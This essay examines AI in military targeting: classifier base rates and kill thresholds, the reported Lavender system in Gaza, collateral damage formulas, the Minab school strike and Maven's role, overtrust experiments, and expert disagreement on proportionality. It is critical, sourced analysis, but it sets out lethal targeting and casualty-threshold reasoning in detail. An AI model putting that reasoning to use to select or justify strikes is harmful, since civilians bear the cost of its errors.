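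The classifier's makers could truthfully advertise it as 95 per cent accurate, because it labels 949 of the 1,000 adults correctly. A program that flagged nobody would score 98 per cent. An accuracy figure is therefore almost useless to a commander who doesn't know how many combatants there are and which people the testers counted.

A further check helps if it is independent. Running the flagged people through another classifier with the same error rates would leave about 16 combatants and two or three civilians. But two programs that draw on the same phone records will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence that a flagged person is a combatant.

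### A confidence threshold is a moral weight

No classifier is certain, so someone has to decide how sure it must be. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a combatant, *W* the badness of wrongly attacking a civilian, and *S* the badness of sparing a combatant. Attacking has an expected cost of $(1-p)W$ and holding fire has an expected cost of $pS$. Attacking has the lower expected cost only if

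$$p > \frac{W}{W+S}$$

The threshold is 0.5 if wrongly attacking a civilian is as bad as sparing a combatant, 0.9 if it is nine times as bad, and 0.99 if it is 99 times as bad.

The formula can also be used to infer values from a threshold. Attacking everyone on the town's list, where the average probability of being a combatant is 0.27, makes sense under the formula only if sparing a combatant is about 2.7 times as bad as killing a civilian. An engineer who sets the threshold at 0.27 or 0.9 is therefore making a moral judgement, even if nobody has discussed it. To raise the list's average to 0.9 without missing more combatants, the classifier would have to flag no more than two civilians instead of 49, an error rate of about 0.2 per cent.

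The formula leaves out the option of waiting to learn more, which Article 57 often requires, and its threshold falls as the target becomes more valuable. If sparing a senior commander would do great harm, the formula could justify killing a man on weak evidence that he is that commander.

The presumption of civilian status in Article 50(1) makes no exception for valuable targets. The treaty does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. If any doubt were enough, nobody could lawfully attack anyone, so in practice an army must decide how much doubt to tolerate. The US Department of Defense used to deny, in its *Law of War Manual*, that customary law contains such a presumption. In 2023 it revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise.

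A stricter reading of the presumption also limits what counts as evidence. Suppose an army knows that 95 of the 100 men in a valley are fighters. A threshold of 0.9 would allow it to shoot any of them on sight, although it knows nothing about any one man except where he is. If the presumption applies to each person individually, the army needs evidence about a man's own role or conduct before it shoots him, and the proportion of fighters around him is not evidence of that kind. A program that rates people by their likeness to others raises the same question.

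### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military reportedly used an AI system called Lavender to rate how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli outlet Local Call, draws on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and had first-hand involvement with AI that generated targets. They said that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one a rating from 1 to 100. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for those characteristics in everybody else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, doesn't name Lavender but suggests characteristics that a machine of this kind could use, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months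 and moving house often.

The computer scientist Rainer Rehak calls the method positive-unlabelled learning in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview he gave with the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock. The program starts with a few confirmed militants and many people whose status nobody has recorded. It can rank those people by how closely they resemble the confirmed militants, but the ranks are not probabilities. An officer could treat a rating of 80 as an 80 per cent chance that someone is a militant only after somebody had checked the ratings against people whose status was known, or at least estimated how many militants the population contained.

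About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred Lavender targets and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining why people were listed or looking at the raw intelligence. At its peak Lavender marked 37,000 people. One officer, "B.", said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, only to make sure the voice was a man's, because the armed wings have no women in their ranks. He said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

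The officers said the army usually bombed these men at home at night with their families present, after tracking software flagged them as being there, and used unguided bombs on the junior ones to save money. One officer said the army permitted up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, and another said up to 15. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. The army several times allowed more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander. Rehak infers that the army set the system to cause at least 1,500 civilian deaths for every 100 targets, but this treats a maximum as a minimum, since an allowance of 15 also permits a strike that kills no civilians.

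The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. They describe Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, and say a person's presence in it can't be the sole basis for an attack (IDF 2024, last updated October 2026). They say an analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides on the strike after an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

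The two accounts of human review could both be partly true, because the military describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. But the accounts contradict each other about the ratings. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He did not name Lavender, and he stressed that people make the decisions, but his lecture is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that it uses any such system.

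The evidence about how officers used the ratings is weaker. Fortune (2024) could not verify the unnamed sources, who also disagree among themselves. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it stopped at about the time the army approved Lavender's lists. Woodcock and Rehak rely on the same kind of anonymous testimony, so their agreement adds little. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) is more useful because it draws on the organization's own research, which found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

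The staff checked people whom Lavender had already selected, so the 90 per cent figure takes the base rate into account. If it is correct, it is far better than the 27 per cent in the invented town, but one selected person in ten would still be a mistake, or 3,700 people if the rate held for the whole list of 37,000. The rate may not have held, because lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less. The figure is also an average. If half the people on a list each have a 0.99 probability of being correctly identified and the other half 0.81, the average is 0.9, but a threshold of 0.9 for each person would remove half of the names. The staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also runs a civil administration, whereas the ICRC's test is whether a person has a continuous combat function.

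One officer defended the practice by saying that only senior commanders were worth an intelligence officer's time. But under the threshold formula, an army should demand more certainty before it kills a man it believes to be junior, because sparing a junior fighter does the army less harm than sparing a commander. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, objects to Lavender by citing the presumption of civilian status. If the officers' account is accurate, the objection is sound, because resembling a militant was enough to put a man on the list, and nobody then had to look for evidence about the man himself.

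### Who gets misclassified

A classifier is more likely to make errors about some people than others. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people who used a phone that had once belonged to one. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

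Some of this bias came from the training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, applying it to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers. The program would then have learned to associate rescue workers' calling patterns with militants. It could flag other people with similar patterns and still match its training labels perfectly.

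The town of 1,000 adults shows how an average can hide this. Suppose that 50 of the 980 civilians are rescue workers and police officers, and that the classifier flags 20 of them and 29 of the other 930 civilians. The total is still 49 and the overall error rate still 5 per cent, but the rate is 40 per cent for the rescue workers and police officers and about 3 per cent for the other civilians.

Checking that each target is male shifts the errors again. If 25 of the 49 civilians on the list are women and all the combatants are men, the check removes the women and leaves 18 combatants and 24 civilian men. The check improves the list by reducing the share of civilians from 73 to 57 per cent, but it does not make the civilian men safer.

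Testing before use could reveal some of these differences if testers measured errors separately for each group. But Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that formal methods and simulations can only partly assess military AI, and that the battlefield has become the testing ground. Tests there are hard to score because an army that kills a man based on a rating may never find out whether the rating was right.

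## Finding out who would be harmed

An attacker who has picked a lawful target still has to forecast how the attack would harm nearby civilians. Armed forces call this a collateral damage estimate. Zając describes it as a prediction of the incidental harm from using a particular weapon against a particular target, in a particular area at a particular time. For instance, an analyst may have to work out whether a 2,000-pound bomb dropped on a bridge would also bring down the flats beside it.

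### What goes into the estimate

The calculation starts with the weapon. Its explosive charge and fuse determine how far blast and fragments travel, and its accuracy determines how far from the aim point it may land. The analyst then considers the structures nearby, because a concrete wall stops fragments that would pass through mud brick, while a concrete roof that collapses may kill everyone under it. The last input is occupancy, the number of people likely to be in each building at that hour. In its simplest form the estimate is

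$$E = \sum_j n_j\, d_j$$

where $n_j$ is the expected number of civilians in building *j* and $d_j$ is the probability that the attack kills a person who is there. Suppose a house near the target holds six people, each with a 0.5 chance of dying, and a block of flats further off holds 80, each with a 0.02 chance. The estimate is 3 + 1.6, or 4.6 deaths. If a delayed fuse makes the bomb explode underground, and this cuts the risk in the house to 0.1 and the risk in the flats to nothing, the estimate falls to 0.6. Commanders can therefore use the estimate to choose a weapon as well as to decide whether to attack.

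Commanders and their staffs already use software to estimate who would be harmed by an attack. Zając says that "what it essentially does is physics, not ethics". He thinks a machine could do this work at least as well as human analysts, and notes that even sceptics about autonomous weapons do not dispute this for the basic calculation.

He is right about $d_j$, since engineers can set off bombs on a test range and measure the results. But $n_j$ depends on how people behave in a war, which nobody can measure there. If relatives have moved into the flats and 160 people live there instead of 80, the expected deaths in that building double, however accurate the blast model is.

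The US Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge some of these limits in *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2012). Their method leaves out weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions, such as those from a burning ammunition store. It also leaves out people whose presence nobody can reasonably predict, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars. Such an estimate would not include the two civilians queuing at the bus stop when the missile hit the militia commander's car, unless somebody had seen them.

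### Zero, three or ten

A single figure can mislead even when all the inputs are correct. Suppose a building has a 70 per cent chance of being empty and a 30 per cent chance of holding ten people, and a strike would kill everyone inside. The most likely toll is zero. The expected toll is

$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 10 = 3$$

although a strike that kills exactly three people is impossible. If the casualty limit is five, both figures fall below it, yet there is a 30 per cent chance that the strike will kill twice the limit.

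The most likely toll is especially misleading over a whole campaign. A hundred such strikes would kill about 300 people, even though an analyst could truthfully have reported a most likely toll of zero for each one. Even in ten strikes, the chance that every building is empty is only $0.7^{10}$, or about 3 per cent. Software that reports only one number hides this risk from the commander, and choosing which number to show is a value judgement rather than a question of physics. A commander who sees all the possible outcomes still has to judge whether the toll would be excessive.

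Watching the building first can help. Suppose a drone circles for an hour and, if people are inside, has an 80 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them. If it sees nobody, the probability that the building is occupied falls from 30 per cent to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7} \approx 0.08$$

and the expected toll falls from three to about 0.8. But people under bombardment tend to stay indoors. If this cuts the drone's chance of seeing anyone to 20 per cent, an hour without a sighting leaves a 26 per cent chance that the building is occupied and an expected toll of about 2.6. The watch has then achieved very little, although the video looks the same in both cases.

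The officers who told +972 Magazine about Lavender also said that in earlier wars the army had watched each house to count the people inside, but that in this war it used software to estimate the number. The software took the number of pre-war residents and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left, so a house that normally held ten people would count as five if half the neighbourhood had gone. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. The Israeli military disputes the officers' account of Lavender.

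The method the officers described can get the average right and still get the number of people in every house wrong. Suppose a street has ten houses with ten residents each. Five families leave, and the other five crowd into the two sturdiest houses. The software assigns five people to each house, which gives the correct total of 50, but eight houses are empty and two hold 25 people each. An attacker who allows up to five deaths per strike could approve a strike on any of the houses, including the two that hold 25 people.

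### Deaths that come later

An attack can harm people who are nowhere near it. Zając imagines a strike on a bridge that also damages the power station next door and cuts off a city's electricity for a few days. People with treatable illnesses die because their phones have run down and they cannot call an ambulance. Legal scholars disagree about whether proportionality covers such deaths, which the literature calls reverberating effects. Zając thinks an ethical estimate must include them because they are predictable, and calls leaving them out indefensible callousness.

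He does not think this is much of an obstacle for machines. Essential infrastructure rarely moves, so staff could compile a database of power stations, waterworks and hospitals and restrict attacks on or near them. Such a list could prevent many deaths, but a commander who wants to hit the bridge anyway could not use it to predict how many people will die. That depends on things a map does not show, such as how much fuel the hospital has for its generator and how soon engineers can repair the cable.

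The indirect toll can be large compared with the direct one. In a city of 500,000 with an annual death rate of five per thousand, about seven people die on an ordinary day. A power cut that raises deaths by 10 per cent for five days kills three or four people, more than the expected toll of the strike on the building that was probably empty. Nobody could say afterwards which of the 38 or so people who died in those five days would otherwise have lived. An army that counts only bodies in the rubble will miss these deaths, and software trained on its records will learn to predict no deaths from power cuts.

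### Comparing estimates with the dead

An army can check its estimates of civilian deaths only by counting the dead afterwards. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq, where a US-led coalition was fighting the Islamic State group (ISIS). They found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged, which was about one in 157. The areas they surveyed may not have been typical of the whole campaign, but only a very unusual sample could explain a gap that large.

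This comparison used counts made after the strikes, so it does not directly measure the error in the forecasts. It does suggest that an army which checked its forecasts against its own casualty records would think them far more accurate than they were. The officers who described Lavender said the Israeli army had stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior militants. If so, it had no way to discover that a house counted as holding five people had held 25.

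Spotting civilians correctly helps only if the information reaches the people who release the bombs. *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes an American strike near Baghuz, Syria, in March 2019. A jet bombed a large crowd of women, men and children, and another aircraft dropped two more bombs on the survivors. An analyst typed "Who dropped that?" while monitoring drone surveillance at an operations centre in Qatar.

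### The school in Minab

All these estimates depend on the attacker knowing what the target is. If planners mistake a school for a barracks, they will count the people inside as soldiers, and even the best model of the blast will predict no civilian deaths in the building. The duty to verify the target therefore comes before any estimate. In case of doubt, Article 52 requires attackers to presume that a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is not in military use.

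On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that there is no final count of the dead and cites Iranian state media for a figure of 168. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited the same media for a figure of at least 175. Iranian officials say that more than 150 people died, including around 120 schoolchildren, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Bloomberg estimated in June that the strike had killed nearly 200 people, including 120 children, and in September it put the number of children at 123.

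The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the Iran school strike, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation. Most of what is known about the investigation comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) carries Bloomberg's June report, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises its September report.

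### What officials told Bloomberg

The error began with outdated American records, which listed the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an elite branch of Iran's armed forces. That label had once been understandable, because satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in the same compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A playground and sports markings also appeared years before the attack, and the school had its own website.

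An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database.

That database dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates. The US Government Accountability Office said in 2020 that it had "long-standing deficiencies", and its replacement is years behind schedule. This is a serious difficulty for Zając's proposal to protect essential sites with a database. The school stayed in the same place but its use changed, and the outdated system that recorded targets also held the military's no-strike lists of protected sites.

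The pace of the operation then left little time to find the mistake. According to The New Indian Express, which also draws on Bloomberg's account, the collapse of diplomatic talks forced staff to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By comparison, when the military began updating several thousand old targets in North Korea in 2017, the critical ones alone took more than a year.

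Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had also cut its civilian-protection team from ten people to one. The officials said nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Imagery specialists, legal advisers, commanders and others reviewed it and remained highly confident in the military label.

Extra reviews add little if they rely on the same source, as with the two classifiers that used the same phone records. If five reviewers work independently and each has a 50 per cent chance of catching an error, the chance that all five miss it is about 3 per cent. If they all rely on the same database entry, that chance may be close to 50 per cent.

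Some reviewers also expected software to catch what they missed. The military was using the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen and helps staff rank targets. Military Times reports that Maven uses Anthropic's language model Claude in the ranking and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir denies that Maven was meant to do this. After the strike, the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

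The officials' account supports the criticism that staff treated a system that assembled intelligence as if it also checked that intelligence. None of this establishes that Maven selected the school, or that any software made the original mistake.

### What the UN mission found

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts that the UN Human Rights Council established in 2022, published its findings in September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the strike and that the strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. The experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that the children were not killed by a stray missile or by the side effects of an attack on the base next door.

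The mission called the school a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence of military use. It said the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was there, without adequately verifying it. The mission considered this worse than negligence because the United States struck "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

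Awareness is the hardest part of that finding to reconcile with what officials told Bloomberg. If every reviewer was confident that the building was military, perhaps none of them was aware of a substantial risk. The mission's case is stronger against the institution than against the reviewers, because the institution had known for years that its database was unreliable and had a warning about this building in another system. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The White House and the State Department reject the report, which is not legally binding.

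The accounts also differ about what the Americans thought they were hitting. Some mention the naval facility or the visiting commander, but one person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the target list described the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that the head of Central Command told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. Even if that were true, it would not make the school a military objective. The planners would have needed to find a target elsewhere on the base and estimate how many children an attack on that target would kill.

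The mission also examined a strike that day on a sports complex and homes in the city of Lamerd, where it says 22 civilians died. Criticism of that strike concerns the weapon, a missile that scatters tungsten pellets over a wide area. Collateral damage estimates are meant to prevent the mistake of choosing such a weapon for a place full of people. Central Command denies launching any strikes into Lamerd that day.

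### People, software or both

In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials blame the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists long before a war. They fault them for failing to recognise changes in the images, and for either missing public information about the school or leaving it out of the database. According to Semafor, AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that the main problem was how close the school was to a military object.

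The former officials are probably right about where the error came from, since the label was older than the software. But the software may still have contributed to the deaths. Maven helped the military process targets faster than people could check them, and if some officers looked less carefully because they expected the system to find mistakes, Maven weakened a human safeguard without replacing it.

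The pace was not a good excuse either. Searching the internet for ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, which 14 people on 12-hour shifts could finish in a day. The school was active on social media, so such a search had a fair chance of finding it. Article 57 requires what is feasible, and this search seems to have been feasible even in the few days available.

Software could reduce the work further. Some targeting experts want a program to compare the target list automatically with public sources such as Google Maps, and in June the Pentagon introduced a similar project. Suppose that ten of 1,000 targets are civilian sites, and that a program flags eight of them along with 10 per cent of the other 990. Analysts would have to examine 107 targets instead of 1,000, and would find eight of the mistakes but miss two. The program helps only if analysts have time to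 check the flagged targets and nobody treats the lack of a flag as proof that a target is lawful.

### Do people correct a machine's advice?

Experiments can partly answer whether people would overrule a machine in such a case. Colin Holbrook, an American cognitive scientist, and his colleagues published two in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They watched a rapid series of images, each with a symbol marking it as an enemy or a civilian, then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to decide from memory whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their minds. The robot's answers were random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong.

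The first experiment had 135 participants, who interacted with a humanlike robot in person or on a screen. The second had 423, who interacted with virtual robots online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision more than half of the time in the first experiment and about two-thirds of the time in the second. Their initial choices were right about 70 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to about 50 per cent after the robot's advice. The robot's physical presence made no difference, and a more humanlike appearance had only a modest effect.

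The participants were not trained officers, nobody's life was at stake, and a memory test with half-second images leaves people unusually unsure. An imagery analyst with an hour and a good photograph might stick to their first judgement more often. But the participants formed their own judgement first, whereas the reviewers of the Minab target apparently started from the database's label, which may make an error even harder to notice.

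Changing one's mind is sensible when the adviser is good. Suppose a person is right with probability *h* and a machine with probability *m*, there are only two possible answers, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the person is right is

$$\frac{h(1-m)}{h(1-m)+m(1-h)}$$

which is above one half only if *h* is greater than *m*. Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Current versions may be better. With those figures, the analyst would be right in about 78 per cent of disagreements. An analyst who gave way two-thirds of the time, as the participants in Holbrook's second experiment did, would end up right in only 41 per cent of them. If the machine were right 95 per cent of the time, the analyst would be right in only 22 per cent of disagreements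 and would usually do better to give way.

Operators need to know how accurate the machine is in the conditions where they use it, and its confidence score may not be a reliable measure of this. An experimental targeting program that the US Air Force described in 2021 was correct about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90 per cent.

Experience with AI also seems to matter, though more of it does not always make people more cautious. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on a new targeting system could therefore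 make officers more trusting of it.

An army could get a second opinion by asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook's participants did this, but most of the time they still deferred to the machine. A stricter procedure would keep the first judgement on file and treat any disagreement as doubt about the target, so the attack could not go ahead until someone had looked at new evidence.

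## Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage

A commander with an accurate estimate of civilian deaths still has to decide whether the military advantage justifies them, and people who agree on the number of deaths can disagree about that. On 9 May 2023 the Israeli military opened an operation in Gaza by killing three senior members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group. The strikes also killed ten other people, including women and children. *Proportionality in Warfare* (Shapira and Shafran Gittleman, 2023) describes the debate about proportionality that the strikes set off.

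Zając, following the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso, divides the judgement into three parts. One of them, the estimate of harm, at least has a natural unit, since analysts can count deaths. But on the reading of the law that Zając reports, the legal test counts only civilian deaths, so it excludes a captured soldier held beside a target, even though he is a non-combatant. Designers who follow the law alone would therefore build software that leaves out some of the non-combatants an attack would kill. Zając thinks an ethical test should include prisoners of war and military hospitals. He would still exclude soldiers who are wounded or surrendering among comrades who fight on, because protecting them would give their side a military benefit.

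### What an attack is worth

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I limits military advantage to gaining ground and to destroying or weakening enemy forces. Frightening a population into surrender by bombing therefore doesn't count, but the commentary doesn't give ground or tanks a fixed value. Zając imagines a tank that blocks a road. Destroying it may be worth a great deal if a general has chosen that road as the main route of an offensive, but little more than destroying any other tank if he has chosen a different road.

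Because a target's military value depends on the attacker's plan, some lawyers think it depends on the attacking commander's state of mind. Zając replies that a commander can be plainly wrong, for instance by overvaluing a useless position, and that a mistaken theory of war does not excuse a disproportionate attack. He would ask what a reasonable commander would think the target was worth. That standard rules out some bad valuations, but reasonable commanders may still value the same target differently because their plans differ.

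The effects of an attack are also hard to forecast. A chess program can score a position because the rules fix what each move can lead to, but no such program exists for war. Zając points out that commanders can often estimate how many people an attack will kill but rarely how many it will save. Lower-ranking soldiers know even less. A gunner may fire at a tank because he is afraid of it, or because it costs millions and his missile costs eighty thousand dollars, without knowing what the general intends. A machine sent to hunt tanks has no more information than the gunner unless someone provides it.

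The people who assess the advantage usually want the attack to succeed. Adil Haque, an American legal scholar, argues that commanders tend to overestimate what their preferred moves will achieve. They may also care more about their own troops than about foreign civilians. The legal scholar Judith Gardam observed that the rule's vagueness favours the military.

### The missing exchange rate

The proportionality test can be written as

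$$E \le kA$$

where *E* is the expected number of civilian deaths, *A* is the military advantage on some scale, and *k* is the number of civilian deaths that one unit of advantage can justify. The Israeli political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls *k* a coefficient, and told the Israel Democracy Institute, in *Study Reveals*, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be". Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common unit measures both of them. A captured hill and a dead child seem to be a clear case.

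Even the harm can't be measured in a single unit once it includes more than deaths. Zając asks whether maiming five people is better than killing one, and how many lives it would be worth to save Notre-Dame. To him, one life and ten lives both seem plausible answers, a thousand seems clearly too many, and a hundred thousand seems insane. He thinks we would also doubt the sanity of anyone who said it was acceptable to make seven families homeless to save a life, but not to make eight homeless. Incommensurability therefore leaves a wide grey area, but some answers are still worse than others.

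The law mostly addresses clear cases. It forbids "excessive" harm, which lawyers commonly read as harm that clearly outweighs the military advantage, and the International Criminal Court's statute makes an attack a crime only if the harm was "clearly excessive". The legal scholar Gary Solis writes that close cases are not violations. On this reading, an army can comply with the law and still kill many people whose deaths an impartial observer would find hard to justify.

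In a 2005 article that Zając quotes, the philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that a nation may prefer its own civilians to enemy civilians, but must weigh its soldiers' lives and enemy civilians' lives roughly equally. In his view, killing 101 enemy civilians to save 100 soldiers need not be disproportionate, but killing significantly more civilians than the number of soldiers saved is wrong. This is close to Luban's view that soldiers may not choose a tactic with a risk transfer ratio above one.

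Zając applies the rate to a case from Solis. An American captain under fire, with two wounded men to evacuate, fired missiles at a building he knew held a mother and her child. He had first tried other ways to drive out the people inside. The missiles killed the mother and child, and probably some Taliban fighters. If the wounded men would otherwise have died, two civilians died for two soldiers, which Hurka's rate permits. If the building had held two mothers with two children each, the rate would have forbidden the strike. But if each wounded man had a 50 per cent chance of surviving without evacuation, the missiles saved one soldier on average and killed two civilians. A machine using Hurka's rate would need a doctor's prognosis as well as a count of the people in the building.

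McMahan's objections to simple weighing apply here too. He accepts counting deaths, but he also asks whether the soldiers' cause is just and whether the civilians at risk stand to gain from the attack. If he is right, two attacks with the same two numbers can differ in whether they are justified, so no single value of *k* works for every attack.

Hurka's rate also can't be applied when nobody knows how many soldiers an attack would save, as is usual when the target is a bridge or a headquarters. Mordechai Kremnitzer, an Israeli jurist, recommends translating the advantage into lives saved on both sides wherever possible, though he admits this is difficult to estimate. The comparison would then be between civilian deaths and lives saved, and the remaining uncertainty would be mostly about the course of the war.

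### What the experts answered

Commanders could manage without a formula if experienced people tended to reach the same judgement. *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they do. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), an earlier Hebrew report on the same experiment, gives the details. The researchers recruited 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American laypeople who broadly resembled the national population.

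Participants read that country B had invaded country A without justification in order to annex territory. After two weeks of heavy losses, A had a chance to bomb B's military headquarters, which would considerably weaken B's ability to run the war. In a separate scenario, A could bomb a fairly small air base, one of three B was using. Both targets were close to densely populated areas, and the chance to attack would probably be gone by the next day. Nobody could predict how far either attack would help A win or reduce its losses. Participants also read that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage.

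Participants first said whether each target was legitimate. More than 90 per cent of the officers and about 90 per cent of the academics accepted both targets, compared with 74 per cent of laypeople for the headquarters and 70 per cent for the air base. Those who accepted a target could then say when A was permitted to attack it: only if no civilians died, at almost any number of civilian deaths, or if deaths did not exceed a number they named. They could also decline to answer. The table gives the numbers they named. The middle half leaves out the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the answers.

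| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half | Air base: median | Air base: middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50–500 | 50 | 15–100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30–200 | 50 | 20–100 |
| Laypeople | 47.5 | 10–100 | 40 | 12–100 |

Even with the most extreme answers removed, the academics' answers about the headquarters differed by a factor of ten. If A's planners expected 100 civilian deaths there, at least a quarter of the officers who named a number would forbid the attack, and at least another quarter would allow it even if the expected toll were 200. Neither the academics' specialty nor the officers' combat experience made any real difference to their answers.

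Statman and colleagues also tested whether participants responded to the value of the target. Academics and officers did, accepting more deaths on average for the headquarters than for the air base. Laypeople showed no clear difference. Academics and officers also chose "no deaths" and "almost any number" less often than laypeople did. They evidently understood that the permissible harm is limited and depends on the advantage, but could not agree on the limit. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016) reports an earlier experiment on the killing of suspected terrorists, in which the judgements of 331 legal experts also responded to relevant facts.

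The test for bias varied details that should not matter. Some participants read that the attack would kill about 30 civilians, some read that the attack had already happened, and the order of the two targets varied. The report concludes that these details influenced academics and laypeople but not officers. The evidence for this is weak, because none of the effects in the report's appendix is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

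Nationality made a clearer difference. American academics and officers gave higher numbers than the others and agreed less among themselves. The researchers measured disagreement by dividing the range of the middle half of each group's answers by the group's median, and they treated a result above one as too much. The academics from outside the United States came closest to meeting that standard, with 1.15 for the headquarters, while the American officers scored 5.43. Statman and colleagues suggest that people grow less sensitive to differences as numbers get larger. That probably explains some of the gap, but dividing by the median should already have removed much of this effect.

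Most of the academics in the experiment never named a number, so the figures for the headquarters rest on 66 academics and 99 officers. Participants also answered alone after reading a few paragraphs, whereas a real commander has a staff and more information. Discussion might have brought their answers closer together.

A more serious difficulty is that we can infer only the product *kA* from an answer. Suppose two officers both accept Hurka's rate, but one thinks destroying the headquarters will save 30 soldiers and the other thinks 200. They will answer 30 and 200, the two ends of the middle half of the officers' answers, although they share a moral view. Kremnitzer lists differing estimates of the advantage as one likely cause of the spread, along with the vagueness of the rule and conflicting moral intuitions. Better intelligence could reduce disagreement about the advantage but not about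 how much a civilian's life should count.

### Process and character instead of numbers

The philosopher Daniel Statman and colleagues conclude that civilians cannot rely on proportionality to protect them, even when armies sincerely try to comply. Experts can reliably recognise grossly excessive harm, but most attacks fall between the extremes. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman, writing after the experiment, say courts will therefore rarely be justified in convicting a soldier of violating proportionality. They think civilians get more protection from the separate duty to cause no more harm than the attack requires.

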